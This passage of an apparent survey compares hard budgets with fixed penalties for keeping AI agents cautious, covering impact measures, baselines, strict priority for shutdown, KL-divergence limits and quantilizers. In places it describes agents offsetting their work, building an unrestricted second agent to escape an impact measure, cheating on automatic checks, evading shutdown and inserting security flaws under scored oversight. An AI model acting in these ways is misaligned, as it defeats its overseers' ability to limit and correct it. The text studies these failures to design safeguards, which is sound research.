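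Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. Lowering a weight relaxes a requirement just as raising a limit does, but it can pass for routine tuning. A language model that must give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody stated that trade. With a limit, the finished model either meets the requirement or doesn't, and loosening the limit visibly changes the problem.

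This advantage depends on who can see the number. A company can keep its budgets private, set loose ones, or change the scorer (the model or rule that measures a cost) so that the same behavior gets a lower score. It can also train with penalties and test the agent against a published limit afterwards. Training with a budget at least lets the company use the published limit as the training limit.

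Ramirez and colleagues largely accept one of the five objections to constraints they discuss: when a quantity is a proxy with no clear threshold, a limit draws a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem justifies. This is a serious concession for cautious agents because impact and divergence are both proxies for harm, and few designers could explain why a divergence of 2 is acceptable and 2.1 is not. A strict reading of the test would leave both as penalties, which could still add up. A budget may still be the better choice because it overlaps with other budgets, but designers then need some evidence for the number, such as the impact or divergence of behavior they have already accepted.

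The other objections are practical. Fixed penalties work with standard training software, and moderate tuning often gives adequate results. Ramirez and colleagues answer that some constrained methods work with much of the same software, and that an acceptable trade-off may still fail to meet a requirement. Constrained training can also oscillate or diverge, because the problems are non-convex and designers must estimate costs from small batches of data. The reply is that penalized problems are just as non-convex and noisy, and that using a fixed weight only shifts the difficulty to choosing that weight.

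The last objection is that a model may meet a limit on its training data and exceed it in use. Ramirez and colleagues rightly point out that penalties do no better, but a company that has promised to stay within a limit still has to check on new data that the model does so.

### The most cautious policy that does the job

Designers can also turn the problem around. They set a minimum usefulness u and look for the most cautious policy that reaches it:

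minimize c(π) subject to U(π) ≥ u.

Researchers who reconstruct hidden quantities from noisy data have long used both capped versions as well as the penalty version. *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* (2012) describes all three. Tikhonov regularization minimizes the data-fitting error plus a weighted penalty, Ivanov regularization minimizes the error while capping the penalized quantity, and Morozov regularization minimizes the penalized quantity while capping the error. As with budgets, either capped version can have a solution that no penalty weight produces.

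The choice between the two capped versions can depend on which number is easier to set. *Algorithms that satisfy a stopping criterion, probably* (2014) favors capping the error because the right error limit is much less uncertain in advance than the right penalty weight or cap on the penalized quantity. The same reasoning applies to agents. If the company knows it must merge 95 percent of its duplicate records before an audit but has no idea what an impact of 4 means, it can set a minimum usefulness more confidently than an impact budget.

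With several costs, the agent needs some way to combine them, and designers may go back to a weighted sum. The weights now only choose among policies that reach the minimum usefulness, so they cannot make the agent idle, as overly strict budgets do. But a minimum that is too high makes the agent reckless. In the four-plan example, a minimum of 4 leads to the modest plan and a minimum of 7 to the thorough one, but a minimum of 8 leads to the extreme plan, with costs of 12, 8 and 10, because no other plan is useful enough. Designers can also keep budgets on the most serious costs, and have the agent stop and ask when no plan meets both the minimum and the budgets.

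*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trains agents this way, requiring a minimum level of task success. An untrained agent can't do the task, so the algorithm at first shifts weight from the penalty to the reward. This makes sense in a simulator, but in a real environment the agent would be least cautious early in training, when it has learned the least.

The minimum can also be set relative to the best possible performance. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) let an agent give up a stated amount of expected reward to reduce its side effects. In one of their examples, a robot that must push a box to a goal quickly dirties a rug that its designers left out of its model. If avoiding the rug took ten times as long, the owner might prefer to have some dirt on it.

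Saisubramanian and colleagues find the smallest allowance that avoids every side effect by solving the task twice, once normally and once with all harmful actions disabled. The allowance is the difference in expected reward between the two solutions. If the task can't be solved without the harmful actions, the user has to choose an allowance.

An agent that may give up a set amount of reward to reduce side effects will give up all of it for even a tiny reduction. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, giving up a quarter of the reward leaves an expected penalty of 3, and giving up half removes the penalty. An agent that may give up half will do so, even if its owner would have accepted a penalty of 3. An impact budget has the opposite flaw, because the agent will use all of it for even a tiny gain in usefulness.

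A relative minimum also depends on how well a reckless agent could do. With an allowance of 3 below the best usefulness, the agent in the four-plan example chooses the thorough plan. If the extreme plan were worth 20 instead of 10, the same allowance would permit only the extreme plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

An agent can also aim for acceptable levels of usefulness and caution instead of maximizing either. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), designers specify a set of acceptable expected totals for several measures. The agent uses further performance and safety criteria to choose a policy whose expected totals fall within that set, and it never combines the measures into a single score.

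### Strict priority

Designers who cannot name any threshold can instead rank the objectives and never sacrifice a higher one to improve a lower one. This is called a lexicographic ordering. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define it as keeping only the policies that are best on the top objective, then the best of those on the next one, and so on. They recommend it when designers want an agent to be as safe as possible but don't know how safe the environment allows it to be.

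*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains the disadvantage of strict priority, which is that an infinitesimal gain on the top objective outranks any gain on the next. Among the four plans, inaction has the lowest penalty of every kind, so ranking any one penalty above usefulness makes the agent do nothing, just as summing all three does.

Skalse and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment where an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding unsafe squares. At every step, the agent had a 10 percent chance of moving in a random direction. One of their lexicographic algorithms was the safest tested but earned no reward. Two others earned the most reward and were about as safe as the better of the constrained methods, so the result depends on the training algorithm as well as the ordering.

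A tolerance makes the ordering less strict by letting the agent keep every policy within a set distance of the best. If the lowest possible impact is zero, a tolerance of 4 is the same as an impact budget of 4, and tolerances of 4, 2 and 2 on the three costs lead to the thorough plan. A budget set without knowing the lowest possible cost may be impossible to meet, but a tolerance always leaves at least one policy.

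Priority also settles conflicts that budgets cannot. Suppose the company cannot leave the records alone and must carry out the unfamiliar, sweeping or unprotected plan. None of these meets all three budgets of 4, 2 and 2. If impact is ranked first and divergence second, the agent takes the unprotected plan despite its risk of 7. If risk is ranked first, it takes the unfamiliar plan. The choice depends on the ranking and takes little account of how badly the plan does on lower-ranked objectives.

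Training such agents is difficult. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods sometimes failed to reach the goal at all. It also notes that the Bellman equation, the recursive formula behind much of reinforcement learning, does not apply to these problems. Skalse and colleagues prove that their methods converge, but one proof requires a tolerance smaller than a gap that designers generally cannot know in advance. In a driving task, all the algorithms they tested had about as many collisions as a random agent but still increased their reward. They describe this as failing gracefully, but when the top objective is safety, it means that the agent pursues its task without having become safe.

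Some recent work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, supports strict priority. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rank shutdown instructions above the task, so that no amount of task value can justify evading shutdown. If both had ordinary finite values, a valuable enough task could justify it.

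Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, but the weights are so far apart that the sum works as a ranking. For the last two objectives, the condition is

α₄ > (2B/|c|) α₅

where α₄ and α₅ are the weights on low impact and the task, B is the largest size of the task score, and |c| is the size of the mildest impact violation. The task score can vary by at most 2B, so no gain on the task makes up for even that violation. With B = 1 and |c| = 0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the task's weight. Summed penalties outweighed every useful action by accident in the customer-records example, but here the designer deliberately makes each safety objective outweigh the task.

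Nayebi proves that, in a single-step game, the best policy under these weights always waits for human approval, tells the truth and has an impact penalty of zero. If the scores and the planning are slightly wrong, the probability of a failure stays below a bound proportional to the errors. Wider margins between the weights lower this bound. Designers have to set the weights by hand, and Nayebi leaves automatic calibration to future work.

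Strict priority suits shutdown instructions because an agent can obey them completely and still do useful work the rest of the time. It suits impact less well because almost any useful action changes what people can do afterwards. Ranking low impact above the task therefore rules out most work, unless the impact measure counts ordinary changes as exactly zero. Designers can avoid this by ranking obedience to shutdown instructions above everything else and setting budgets for quantities that vary by degree, such as impact and risk.

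## Setting a budget for impact

An impact limit of 4 is meaningful only if designers specify what they are measuring, what they compare it with and the period over which they add it up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field's research problems, suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. Later researchers developed several ways to measure impact.

### What the number measures

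Counting physical changes does not work as a way to measure impact. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would count as a trivial change compared with moving that much mass. The two best-known measures are therefore based on what the agent could still achieve after an action.

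The first is attainable utility preservation. Designers choose N auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect on the i-th of them after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The impact of a is the average change in these values:

I(s, a) = (1/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) subtracts a multiple of an action's impact from the reward at every step. Suppose doing nothing leaves the attainable returns on three auxiliary goals at 10, 8 and 6, and an action changes them to 9, 8 and 8. The action's impact is the average size of these changes, (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. An earlier version of the measure divides the total change by the total attainable return under inaction, which gives 3/24, or 12.5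 percent. A percentage is a better unit for a budget because multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten doesn't change it.

Relative reachability asks how much harder it has become to get to other states of the world. Let ρ(x; y) be the highest expected value of γⁿ that any policy achieves, where n is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The impact of being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is

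d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(ρ(s′; y) − ρ(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| states y. Take a database with only two states, original and merged, and let γ be 0.9. If the agent merges the records but keeps a backup, it can return to the original in one step, and the impact is (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05. Without a backup it can never return, and the impact is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. Any budget between these numbers allows the reversible merge and forbids the irreversible one. But the numbers depend on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the reversible merge has an impact of only 0.005.

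Relative reachability counts only losses in the agent's abilities, while attainable utility preservation also counts gains, so a limit on the latter also restrains the agent from acquiring power. But both measures consider only what the agent itself can do, and Naiff and Goel report an argument that the agent could build a second, unrestricted agent to gain the power on its behalf. A budget would not prevent this, because the impact measure would still not count the second agent's abilities.

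In other ways, a limit requires less of the measure than a penalty does. Naiff and Goel point out that, with a fixed tolerance for impact, the measure mainly has to be right for low-impact behavior. A budget of 4 forbids a plan whether its impact is 12 or 1,200, but a penalty may allow the plan at 12 and not at 1,200. They also suggest settling disagreements between people by using the highest impact that anyone assigns to an action. A budget of 4 on this maximum is the same as a budget of 4 on each person's measure, so adding people who see less impact doesn't make the agent more cautious.

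### Choosing the baseline

Any measure of change needs a baseline, and each of the usual choices causes trouble.

| Baseline | What it represents | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent was switched on | The agent has reason to reverse changes that other people make |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent has reason to undo the results of its own task |
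| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent does nothing from this step on | The agent has no reason to clean up after itself |

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, illustrates the second problem with a vase on a conveyor belt. An agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

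Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset, but some offsetting is useful. In another example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. To catch such delayed effects, the stepwise measure simulates the agent opening the door and then doing nothing. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it plans to close the door. Under a tight budget, this penalty would prevent the agent from going shopping.

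A budget changes the incentive to offset. Under a penalty, the agent gains from undoing its work whenever the drop in measured impact reduces the penalty by more than the undoing reduces reward. Under a slack budget, it gains nothing by putting the first vase back or closing the door. Both incentives return if the budget binds, since undoing one change makes room for another. They also return if designers break ties in favor of lower impact and undoing a change doesn't reduce reward.

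Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a highway stops acting, the car will probably crash. Measured against a baseline of inaction, steering safely has a large impact and crashing has none, so a tight budget would forbid the agent to steer. Lindner and colleagues consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem, although experts can sometimes write a default policy that they know is safe.

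### A cap per step or a cap on the total

Attainable utility preservation measures impact at every step, so designers can cap the impact of each step or the total. A cap per step stops a single drastic action but not a long series of small ones. If the agent in the customer-records example works every night for a month, a cap of 4 per night allows a total impact of 120. A total cap of 4 prevents this, but the agent may use it all in one action. Designers who want to prevent both drastic actions and gradual accumulation need both caps.

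Designers also have to decide whether undoing a change gives back some of the budget. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier post by Alex Turner, the agent adds up the absolute impact of every action, so a later action can never cancel the impact of an earlier one. Splitting an action into smaller parts doesn't lower the total either.

Naiff and Goel describe another proposal, which charges the agent at each step for the change in its distance d from the baseline. With the usual discounting, the charges add up to

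Σ γᵗ(γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ) = γᵀd_T

if the agent starts at the baseline and stops after T steps. Everything in between cancels, so the total depends only on where the agent ends up. It may make a mess on the way if it cleans up before the end. Discounting also weakens the cap in long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, a final distance of 100 counts as only about 0.66, so designers should cap the undiscounted distance.

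A total cap also requires the agent to keep a record of past impact. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes an agent that would never plan to press a certain useful but penalized button more than five times. But if the presses keep failing, the agent makes a new plan after each one and may go on pressing indefinitely, because it counts only the penalties for future presses. The post's remedy is to include past penalties in any plan that involves further action.

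### Search radius and exchange rate

Turner returned to the question of how much impact to allow in his 2020 post as TurnTrout. Let u(p) be the utility of a plan p, I(p) its impact and R a number that the designer chooses. The agent can use R as a search radius,

maximize u(p) subject to I(p) ≤ R

or as an exchange rate between impact and utility,

maximize u(p) − I(p)/R.

The first form is an impact budget, and the second is a penalty with weight 1/R. In both, the agent does nothing when R is small enough and ignores impact when R is large enough.

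TurnTrout proves that every plan the agent chooses under some exchange rate is also one it would choose under some radius. Suppose p is the best plan at exchange rate R, and the radius is p's impact, I(p). Any other plan q within this radius has at most as much impact as p. If q also had more utility, it would score higher than p at R, which contradicts the assumption. So p is the best plan within the radius.

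The converse is false, as the plans in one of the post's figures show. The table leaves out two plans that are worse than the weak plan on both counts.

| Plan | Utility | Impact | Radius at which it is best | Exchange rate at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 1 | Below 0.57 |
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.7 | None |
| Fair | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 to 3 | 0.57 to 0.65 |
| Good | 5 | 3 | 3 to 4.5 | 0.65 to 1.5 |
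| Catastrophe | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 and above | 1.5 and above |

The last column comes from comparing neighboring plans. The catastrophe has 1 more unit of utility and 1.5 more units of impact than the good plan, so it scores higher once R passes 1.5.

### When the penalty leaves more room

The exchange rates and radii in the table have different units, so their raw values can't be compared. Dividing every utility by ten would raise all the exchange rates tenfold and leave the radii unchanged. The catastrophe appears at 1.5 under the exchange rate and at 4.5 under the radius, but this does not contradict Turner's argument that the penalty keeps catastrophes out of reach for longer. Only the ratio between the R that first gives an acceptable plan and the R that first gives a catastrophe can be compared between the two methods.

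By that standard, the figure supports Turner. R has to grow by a factor of about 2.3 to get from the good plan to the catastrophe when it is used as an exchange rate, but only 1.5 when it is used as a radius. But if the fair plan is already acceptable, the factor is about 2.6 for both.

Other numbers reverse the result. Suppose the only alternatives to inaction are a reasonable plan with a utility of 2 and an impact of 0.5, and a catastrophe with a utility of 4.5 and an impact of 6. As the exchange rate rises, the agent switches to the reasonable plan at 0.25 and to the catastrophe at 2.2, which is 8.8 times higher. As the radius grows, the agent makes the same switches at 0.5 and 6, which is 12 times higher.

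With one reasonable plan (utility u, impact i) and one catastrophe (utility U, impact I), the factor is I/i for the radius and

u(I − i) / (i(U − u))

for the exchange rate, provided the reasonable plan ever becomes best. The exchange rate leaves more room exactly when

U < (2 − i/I)u.

So Turner's claim holds when the catastrophe is less than about twice as useful as the reasonable plan by the agent's flawed standard. If the catastrophe offers more utility per unit of impact than the reasonable plan, no exchange rate selects the reasonable plan. This would happen in the last example if the catastrophe's utility rose from 4.5 to 30, but the margin for choosing the radius would still be a factor of 12.

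Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, described a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and concluded that a constraint was better. Turner replied that utility in the post lies between 0 and 1. This answers the objection if acceptable plans already score above roughly a half. But rescaling an unbounded reward to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the catastrophic plan's utility is still the same multiple of the reasonable plan's. The reward has to level off once the agent has done the job well.

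### A buffer before the first catastrophe

Designers can't list every plan, so TurnTrout looks for a guarantee that needs only a few estimates. An agent has an α-buffer if the smallest R at which a catastrophe could appear is at least 1 + α times the R at which a satisfactory plan is certain to have appeared.

In the post's example, utility runs from 0 to 1, the best and worst satisfactory plans differ in utility by 0.3, and every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any satisfactory plan. If i is the largest impact of a satisfactory plan, then at an exchange rate R above i/0.3, or about 3.3i, the best satisfactory plan has a penalty of less than 0.3, so it beats every plan less useful than the worst satisfactory one. A catastrophe has a penalty of at least 10i/R and a utility of at most 1, so it cannot beat inaction until R reaches 10i. The second threshold is three times the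 first, which makes a 2-buffer.

The bound improves if the utility of the worst satisfactory plan is known, say 0.4. The catastrophe then has to score higher than that plan instead of inaction. It adds at most 0.6 in utility and at least 9i in impact, so it cannot score higher before R = 15i, and the factor rises to 4.5. The post calls this a 4.5-buffer, but by its own definition it is a 3.5-buffer.

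The calculation is shorter for a budget. A limit of i allows a satisfactory plan, and no limit below 10i allows a catastrophe, so the factor is 10. Turner acknowledged in the comments that the criterion is simpler for constraints. The budget's guarantee is also always stronger than the penalty's, because the utility terms in the penalty's formula can only reduce the ratio of impacts. The exchange rate may leave a wider margin for a particular set of plans, as in the figure, but designers would need to know the plans to rely on it.

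The extra room also allows for measurement errors. Suppose the impact measure may be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. A satisfactory plan could then register as 2i and a catastrophe as only 5i, and any budget from 2i up to just below 5i still separates them. If the error can reach a factor of 4, the ranges overlap and no budget is sure to work. The low end of the safe range is better because an agent tends to use whatever budget it has.

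All of this assumes that catastrophes have ten times the impact of acceptable plans. TurnTrout admits that the argument for such a ratio will be informal. The argument depends entirely on the impact measure. If an agent finds a catastrophic plan that the measure scores as small, the plan will meet the budget.

### Starting small

A buffer gives the distance between two values of R, but not where either lies. TurnTrout poses a puzzle in which a team has proved that its agent has a 1-buffer and plans to start at R = 1 and increase R modestly. The plan is unsafe because R = 1 may already be beyond the first catastrophe.

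The remedy is to measure impact in units of something harmless. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent has a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and the unit is the agent's estimate of the impact of using it. To guard against an unusual estimate, designers can use the smallest nonzero estimate from 50 similar actions, or from all the estimates so far. They also need to heavily penalize any action that the agent expects to enlarge the unit, because a larger unit would loosen the limit.

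The post then divides the total impact by the unit and by an allowance N, and subtracts the result from a utility between 0 and 1. Any plan with more than N units of impact scores below zero and loses to inaction. The penalty therefore sets a hard cap of N paperclips' worth of impact, but it also discourages impact below the cap.

TurnTrout recommends starting R at one unit and raising it by one unit at a time. With a factor of 3 between the first satisfactory plan and the first catastrophe, designers could double R each time without skipping the safe range. If the first satisfactory plan needs about 1,000 units, doubling takes 10 increases instead of 999. Designers must stop raising R as soon as the agent does the job well enough.

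### Why the scale is hard to find

Lindner and colleagues share Naiff and Goel's doubts about lowering a penalty weight until the agent does its job. Even if some weights work, a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may skip them all. For the plans in TurnTrout's figure, the agent does nothing at weights above about 1.76 and picks the catastrophic plan at weights below about 0.67. A designer who starts at 3.5 and subtracts 1.5 each time would try 3.5, 2 and 0.5, and so skip every acceptable plan.

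An experiment by Turner and colleagues shows how quickly an agent can become idle as the penalty weight rises. They used SafeLife, a game in which an agent builds and removes patterns of cells on a large grid and can easily destroy fragile green patterns by accident. On one task, they trained agents with attainable utility preservation and a single auxiliary reward, gradually raising the penalty weight during training. With a final weight of 0.1, the agent earned 98 percent as much reward as an agent without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

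Lindner and colleagues also note that a penalty weight implies a constraint, so a designer who has found a weight that works can measure the impact of the resulting policy and use it as the budget. In the customer-records example, an impact penalty with weight 1 led to the thorough plan, which has an impact of 4, so the budget would be 4.

Designers can also compare many budgets without retraining if the agent accepts the limit as an input. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains such agents and suggests using the curve of return against budget to choose the limit. Its experiments use general safety costs, not impact measures. A serious problem with using the curve for impact is that it shows how much usefulness each budget increase adds, but not whether the new plan is a catastrophe. In TurnTrout's figure, the curve rises from 5 to 6 at the catastrophe, a smaller increase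 than the two before it.

People may also fail to recognize that the agent has left the safe range, and raising the limit slowly helps only if they can tell when to stop. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers do not.

Some problems come from the impact measure itself, and changing its scale can't solve them. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes the weather, so moving across a room and causing a hurricane may both look like large departures from inaction. A budget then allows either nearly everything or nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular histories.

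Their example of a chemical plant has a different flaw. It measures impact by the mass of waste, so an agent may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Lowering the limit on mass could even rule out the harmless reaction first. The plant needs a separate limit on toxic waste.

### Experiments that cap impact

Such experiments are rare. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It gives agents one reward for the task and another for keeping the environment close to a baseline, and compares several ways of combining the two based on strict priority. In one version, the agent must first reach a threshold on the low-impact reward and then do as well as it can on the task. This works like an impact budget,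 except that the agent still has a preferred action when it cannot meet the threshold.

The thresholded agents could find policies that balanced the task and its side effects. During training, however, they sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of missing the threshold was too high. Vamplew and colleagues also found that noisy value estimates interfere with this kind of action selection. A hard threshold is plausibly more sensitive to noise than a weighted sum, because a small error near the limit can turn an allowed action into a forbidden one.

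*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) sets a budget for the rate of bad outcomes rather than for impact. Several weaker models score each action an agent proposes, and the impact penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores of a safe default action, as in attainable utility preservation. The designer sets a target rate of bad outcomes, and to meet it, an algorithm raises the penalty weight after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one.

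Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, a coding agent wrote three solutions, and the most thorough one had an even chance of carrying instructions to insert a security flaw. Always choosing the least thorough solution solved 12 percent of the problems, and none of the chosen solutions had a flaw. Always choosing the most thorough one solved 29 percent, but 55 percent of the chosen solutions had a flaw. With a target flaw rate of 5 percent, the method chose flawed solutions in exactly 5 percent of cases and solved 14.3 percent of the problems.

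The method stayed within its limit but gained only 2.3 percentage points over the most cautious choice. It also has to learn which past actions caused harm, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Such catastrophes are the main reason for limiting impact directly. However, no published experiment appears to place a hard cap on attainable utility preservation or relative reachability and compare it with the usual penalty.

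## Setting a budget for divergence from a trusted policy

Limits on divergence are far more common than limits on impact. Developers who train a language model on human preferences use a reward model to predict those preferences, and it tends to make larger errors on answers unlike the ones it learned from. Limiting the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the reference policy helps to keep these errors small. In a single situation, the divergence is

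D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

where π₀ is the reference policy, π is the agent's policy and the sum runs over all actions a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always takes the same action has a divergence of −log π₀(a). That is 0.7 nats if the reference policy takes the action half the time, 4.6 nats if it does so one time in 100, and infinite if it never does.

### How the budget determines the policy

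Under a budget of K nats, the agent maximizes its expected reward Σ π(a)r(a) subject to D(π‖π₀) ≤ K. Let β be the Lagrange multiplier on this budget. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the Lagrangian, so r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior, the reference policy, on evidence that favors high-reward actions. A large β keeps the agent close to the reference policy. As β falls, the divergence grows, and the right β is the one at which it reaches K.

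Suppose the reference policy for the customer-records agent picks the modest plan 60 percent of the time, the thorough plan 39 percent and the extreme plan 1 percent. The rewards are the plans' usefulness scores of 4, 7 and 10 respectively.

| KL budget (nats) | β | Modest | Thorough | Extreme | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 60% | 39% | 1% | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.61 | 39% | 58% | 3% | 5.9 |
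| 0.5 | 1.62 | 17% | 71% | 12% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 8% | 68% | 24% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 27% | 73% | 9.2 |
| 4.61 or more | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

With any budget above zero, the agent raises the probability of the extreme plan above 1 percent, because it shifts probability toward whatever has the highest reward. A budget of half a nat makes the plan 12 times more likely.

The formula also implies that two actions with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that, for models trained on rewards from automatic checkers, the share of passes obtained by cheating is therefore the same under any KL budget. If the reference policy passes a check honestly 10 percent of the time and by cheating 1 percent of the time, cheats make up one eleventh of passes both before and after training, although both kinds of pass become more frequent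 as the budget grows.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

Developers often fix β in advance and subtract β times the divergence from the reward. The effect of a fixed β, like that of any penalty weight, depends on the scale of the reward. With β at 3.61, doubling all the rewards in the example would raise the divergence from 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Those values don't apply to other rewards. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on a reward derived from a teacher's own training, and nobody can recover the scale of that reward from the finished teacher. No single coefficient suits every teacher and student, so the method adjusts the coefficient during training.

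Even with the same reward and the same β, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sometimes ended up with quite different divergences when they changed only the random seed. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each update:

e = (D − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

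β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 6 nats and the current divergence is 9, the relative error of 0.5 exceeds the clipping limit, so β rises by 2 percent. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. If the divergence stays below the target, β keeps shrinking toward zero, as the multiplier of a slack budget should. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing.

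*Pixelis* (2026) uses a controller that also responds to accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing. It keeps the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token (a word or piece of a word). The lower limit may help training, but a caution mechanism doesn't need one.

A controller can also react too late. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the model moved so far from its starting point that the KL penalty dominated the reward, which began to drop midway through training. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues had trouble with fixed coefficients too. Once their agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They instead designed a network that takes the budget as an input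 and cannot exceed it, and raised the budget gradually during training.

Whatever the method, developers have to keep measuring divergence from the same reference policy. Some periodically replace the reference with the current model, which resets the measured divergence to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds of training with coefficient β lead to the same policy as one round with β/k, a much weaker restraint. In its experiments, however, the resets gave higher true reward than a single round, which the theory doesn't explain. Resets may therefore improve quality, but they can let divergence from the original policy exceed the budget many times over.

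### Capping the probability ratio

The KL divergence is an average, so an agent can stay within a budget and still make a few actions enormously more likely. The alternative is to cap the ratio itself:

π(a) ≤ t π₀(a) for every action a.

For a given t, the agent gets the most reward by taking the top 1/t of the reference policy's probability, ranked by reward, and multiplying it by t. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents of this kind, which Jessica Taylor named quantilizers. A 1 percent quantilizer picks at random from the best 1 percent of what the reference policy would do. It makes no event more than 100 times as likely as the reference policy does. The KL divergence is an average of the log ratios between the two policies' probabilities, so it is at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

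In the three-plan example, a 50 percent quantilizer picks the extreme plan 2 percent of the time, the thorough plan 78 percent and the modest plan 20 percent. Its expected reward is 6.46 and its divergence is 0.33 nats. A KL budget of the same size raises the expected reward to 6.54, but the agent then picks the extreme plan 8 percent of the time.

The cap also gives a simple guarantee about harm. If h(a) ≥ 0 is the harm from action a, then

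Σ π(a)h(a) ≤ t Σ π₀(a)h(a)

so a 1 percent quantilizer causes at most 100 times the expected harm of the reference policy, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. A KL budget guarantees much less. Suppose the reference policy causes some disaster with probability p and the agent causes it with probability q. The divergence is then at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the budget limits q only through this expression. With p at one in a million, a ratio cap of 100 keeps q at or below one in 10,000. A KL budget of 4.6 nats allows q to reach 38 percent, and even a budget of 0.1 nats allows 1.2 percent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about cheating on automatic checks: a KL bound keeps it rare only if both the bound and the reference policy's own rate of cheating are small.

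A KL budget limits expected harm if extreme harms are rare enough under the reference policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an inequality that also applies here. If harm under the reference policy follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a budget of K nats can raise expected harm by at most σ√(2K), or about three standard deviations for 4.6 nats.

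Designers can get a ratio cap without solving for the policy by using best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the n answers is, so the probability of harm is at most n times the reference policy's.

If an agent quantilizes each action separately, the ratios multiply. Choosing twice from the top 1 percent can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times likelier than under the trusted policy, so the cap has to apply to the whole plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time.

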